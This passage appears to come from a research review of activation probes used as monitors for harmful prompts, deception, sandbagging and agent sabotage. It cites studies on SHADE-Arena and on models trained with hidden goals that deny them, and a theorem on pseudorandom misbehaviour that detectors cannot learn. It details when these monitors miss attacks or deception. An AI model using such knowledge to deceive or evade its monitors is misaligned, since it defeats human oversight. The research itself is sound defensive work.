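| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| Attention within short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.64% |

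The first two probes use the same linear boundary to score each token. The first averages the scores over the whole prompt, while the second takes the highest value of their moving average. Switching from the first to the second cut the share of missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the linear scores already contained the evidence needed to detect most of these attacks.

Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short stretch of high scores. If 10 neighbouring tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the mean is −0.94, barely different from that of a harmless prompt, but the highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens is 5. However, a long harmless prompt also has many chances to contain a short stretch with a high score, which is why the second probe raised so many false alarms.

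An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. In this study it also passes each activation through a small neural network first, so its decision boundary can be curved. It still missed 87.9% of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues solved most of the problem by computing the weighted average within windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest result. They don't report an attention probe without the neural network in their table, so we can't tell how much of the lower overall error comes from the learned weights and how much from the network.

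Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the prompts, had an overall error of 2.04%. When a probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the combined error was lower than with either alone, although the uncertainty was large.

Hollinsworth and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the boundary from that of the pooling. They trained probes on FIBS, a set of about 163,000 transcripts labeled for whether the model states something it believes to be false. They then tested whether the probes could detect sabotage by AI agents that worked on an ordinary task while following instructions to pursue a hidden one. After each action, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. A probe's score was the difference between its readings after the answers "No" and "Yes".

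Their linear probe reads one token at each of six layers and averages the results over the layers that train well. A second probe has the same inputs but uses a small neural network at each layer. Two larger probes combine information from many tokens and layers, one through products of activation entries and the other through a small transformer. When the monitored model was Kimi K3, the results on SHADE-Arena, a test with 14 sabotage scenarios, were:

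| Probe | What changes from the row above | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token | | 0.89 |
| Neural network, one token | Boundary | 0.94 |
| Products or transformer, many tokens and layers | Inputs and capacity | 0.98 |

The increase from 0.89 to 0.94 is the clearest gain from a nonlinear boundary in any of these studies, since both probes read the same activations. The next increase can't be attributed to pooling alone, because the larger probes are also more flexible. For the other large models, all four probes scored within 0.05 of one another, so the gain is not general. Kimi K3 would be a good model for investigating the cause, by checking whether the neural network's extra detections lie along an ordered curve or belong to kinds of sabotage with their own directions.

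In the smallest Qwen model, the wording of the question mattered more than the type of probe. Rewording the question changed a probe's AUC by up to 0.33, compared with at most 0.06 in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

The best probes also did slightly better than language models that read the agent's actions, with an AUC of 98.7% versus 97.7% on SHADE-Arena. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For the largest Qwen agent, the probe based on products flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a Kimi K3 monitor. The researchers set each threshold on the same steps used for testing, so a deployed monitor might have a different false-alarm rate.

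### More data and better-chosen directions

Training data can matter as much as pooling. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data of their attention probe, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, with the same architecture. Training then took 22 times as much compute, so they preferred to change the pooling. Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the amount of training data for their three largest models from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, and performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving up to the full data set.

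More varied training data doesn't always help. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained linear probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture. No single type was best throughout, but the mixture was not best on any test set. At both layers, training on omissions worked best for detecting denials of hazardous knowledge, which makes sense because such denials withhold information.

A probe can also put its weight on the wrong part of its training data, even when the right information is there. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception and tested it on unfamiliar data. The probe's AUC was 0.706 for dishonest reports about insider trading and 0.606 for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). New linear probes trained on the unfamiliar data, using only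 the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, reached 0.87 for sandbagging and about 0.94 or more on the other sets, so the information was available to a linear probe.

They next searched for a smaller set of components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the one that most improved detection on labelled examples of the unfamiliar data, while still fitting the probe's weights on role-playing alone. The AUC rose to 0.929 on held-out insider-trading reports with about 15 components, and to 0.832 for sandbagging with about 14. The components the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activation.

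This search needs labels from the new domain, which a developer often lacks. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the examples at both ends of each component and judge whether the contrast would hold in other settings. The 19 components with the best ratings gave AUCs of 0.881 for insider trading and 0.662 for sandbagging, which closes 78% of the gap to the search's result in the first case but only 25% in the second.

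Yoo and Skapars think the original probe relied on surface features of the role-playing data. That is plausible, but dropping components could also fix an error caused by the data lying on a curve. In the earlier example with training data at 0° and 60° on a circle, the probe gave 240° the same score as 0°. If we delete the second coordinate, the score becomes −0.5 cos θ, which is −0.5 at 0° and 0.25 at 240°. A threshold at −0.4 then separates 0° from 60°, 120°, 180° and 240°. The success of a smaller subspace is therefore evidence for a linear fix, but it doesn't establish why the first probe failed.

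### Testing other explanations for a missed case

A probe may react to keywords instead of the property it is supposed to detect. The Gemini results suggest that this happens to some extent. The linear probe with mean pooling raised false alarms on 1.05% of ordinary short prompts, but on 11.4% of harmless prompts about cybersecurity. For the windowed attention probe, the rates were 0.7% and 6.7%. A developer can test for reliance on keywords with pairs of texts that have the same intent but different vocabulary, and pairs that have the same vocabulary but different intent. If the probe relies on keywords, its score will follow the vocabulary. A nonlinear probe trained on the same texts may well make the same mistakes, because the keywords predict its labels too. If a linear probe misses cases because the manifold is curved, the misses should cluster in one range of the variable, whatever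 the wording.

A probe that reads only the final token misses evidence that appears earlier if the model doesn't carry it forward. Applying the same probe, without retraining, to every token of a missed case tests for this. If an earlier token scores high, the boundary works and the probe was reading the wrong place. The test also needs harmless texts of similar length for comparison, because the highest of many scores tends to be high by chance. If curvature caused the miss instead, a linear probe should fail at the same token and layer where a nonlinear probe trained on the same data succeeds.

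Two further probes can test whether the original linear probe failed because its training data differed from the data in use. The developer first labels some of the missed cases, trains a new linear probe on part of them and tests it on the rest. Testing on held-out cases is essential because a linear probe on vectors with 4,096 entries can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples perfectly. If the new probe works, the property is linearly readable in these cases. The developer then trains one linear probe on the old and new data together. If it works on both, the original probe failed because its training data lacked such cases. If it fails while a nonlinear probe succeeds, the boundary must be nonlinear, though not necessarily because the variable is curved.

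The data may lack examples from part of a curve. Ordering the missed cases, for example by severity, within a single topic and format can help detect this. If the cases lie along a curve, the original probe's score should rise with severity, level off and then fall. A change of topic or format would more likely shift the score by a similar amount at every level of severity.

### A limit for every kind of probe

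Even the most flexible probe can fail if the pattern is too complex to learn. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, proves a version of this using cryptography. The paper's "liar" is a model that represents its behaviour as harmful and hides this, while a "fanatic" represents the same behaviour as good. Haralambiev argues that probes detect the liar's internal conflict, which the fanatic lacks.

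The theorem has three premises:

1. One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe that they exist. They can be used to build pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key.
2. A pseudorandom function determines on which inputs the model misbehaves, and the resulting yes-or-no pattern is balanced, so that guessing is right half the time.
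3. The detector has to run in a practical amount of time, which also limits how many examples it can learn from.

It follows that no detector can do noticeably better than guessing at predicting whether the model will misbehave on new inputs. Suppose one were right 60% of the time. We could train it on outputs of an unknown function and test it on new inputs. It would score about 60% if the function were pseudorandom and 50% if it were truly random, so we could tell the two apart, which the first premise rules out. The argument applies to polynomial probes and neural networks as much as to linear probes. A large network could represent the pattern but couldn't learn it from examples.

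The argument is weaker for activations than for inputs. Haralambiev argues that the limit also applies to probes because a practical computation produces the activations from the input. But that computation uses the secret key, which is stored in the model's weights, and the detector in the proof doesn't have the key. If the model acts on the pattern, it must compute whether to misbehave, and a probe might read the result directly from the activation. This may be easy at the last layer, because the model's output scores are linear functions of the activation. The limit therefore holds for a probe only if the activations it reads don't reveal the result, for instance because the model hasn't computed it yet.

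The paper's experiment doesn't test the theorem either. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to respond with hostility to questions about losing weight. One did so directly, and the other first justified the hostility as protecting the user. In the middle layers, a difference-of-means probe flagged the first version 96% of the time, the second 21% and the original model 33%. But any classifier could learn to recognize questions about weight, and the experiment included no nonlinear probes. When Haralambiev supplied a justification written by someone else, another probe flagged both versions every time, so its output depended on the exact text.

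Hollinsworth and colleagues found a related case with a much more flexible, transformer-based probe. They trained a model to pursue a hidden commercial goal with one group of customers, to behave normally with another, and to deny having the goal. The probe identified false denials to the first group with an AUC of 99.7%. For the same denials to the second group, the AUC was 75%, and the probe flagged only 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent the denial as false in the second setting. If so, changing the shape of the boundary would not help, because the signal the probe detects is absent.

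Ordinary models probably don't come close to the theorem's worst case. Their misbehaviour usually depends on things like the topic, the opportunity or the chance of being caught, and these leave patterns that a probe can learn. A balanced pseudorandom pattern of misbehaviour would also be easy to notice from behaviour alone. If the model misbehaved on half of all inputs, ten random prompts would have a 99.9% chance of revealing it.

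Ordinary training is also a practical procedure that learns from examples, so by the theorem's logic it couldn't learn a given pseudorandom pattern from examples of when to misbehave. Someone would have to build the pattern in deliberately, or it would have to arise as a by-product of training for something else. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to rationalise its behaviour could push it toward such patterns, but calls their actual complexity an open question. Haralambiev also accepts that a nonlinear probe may detect simpler patterns that a linear one misses.
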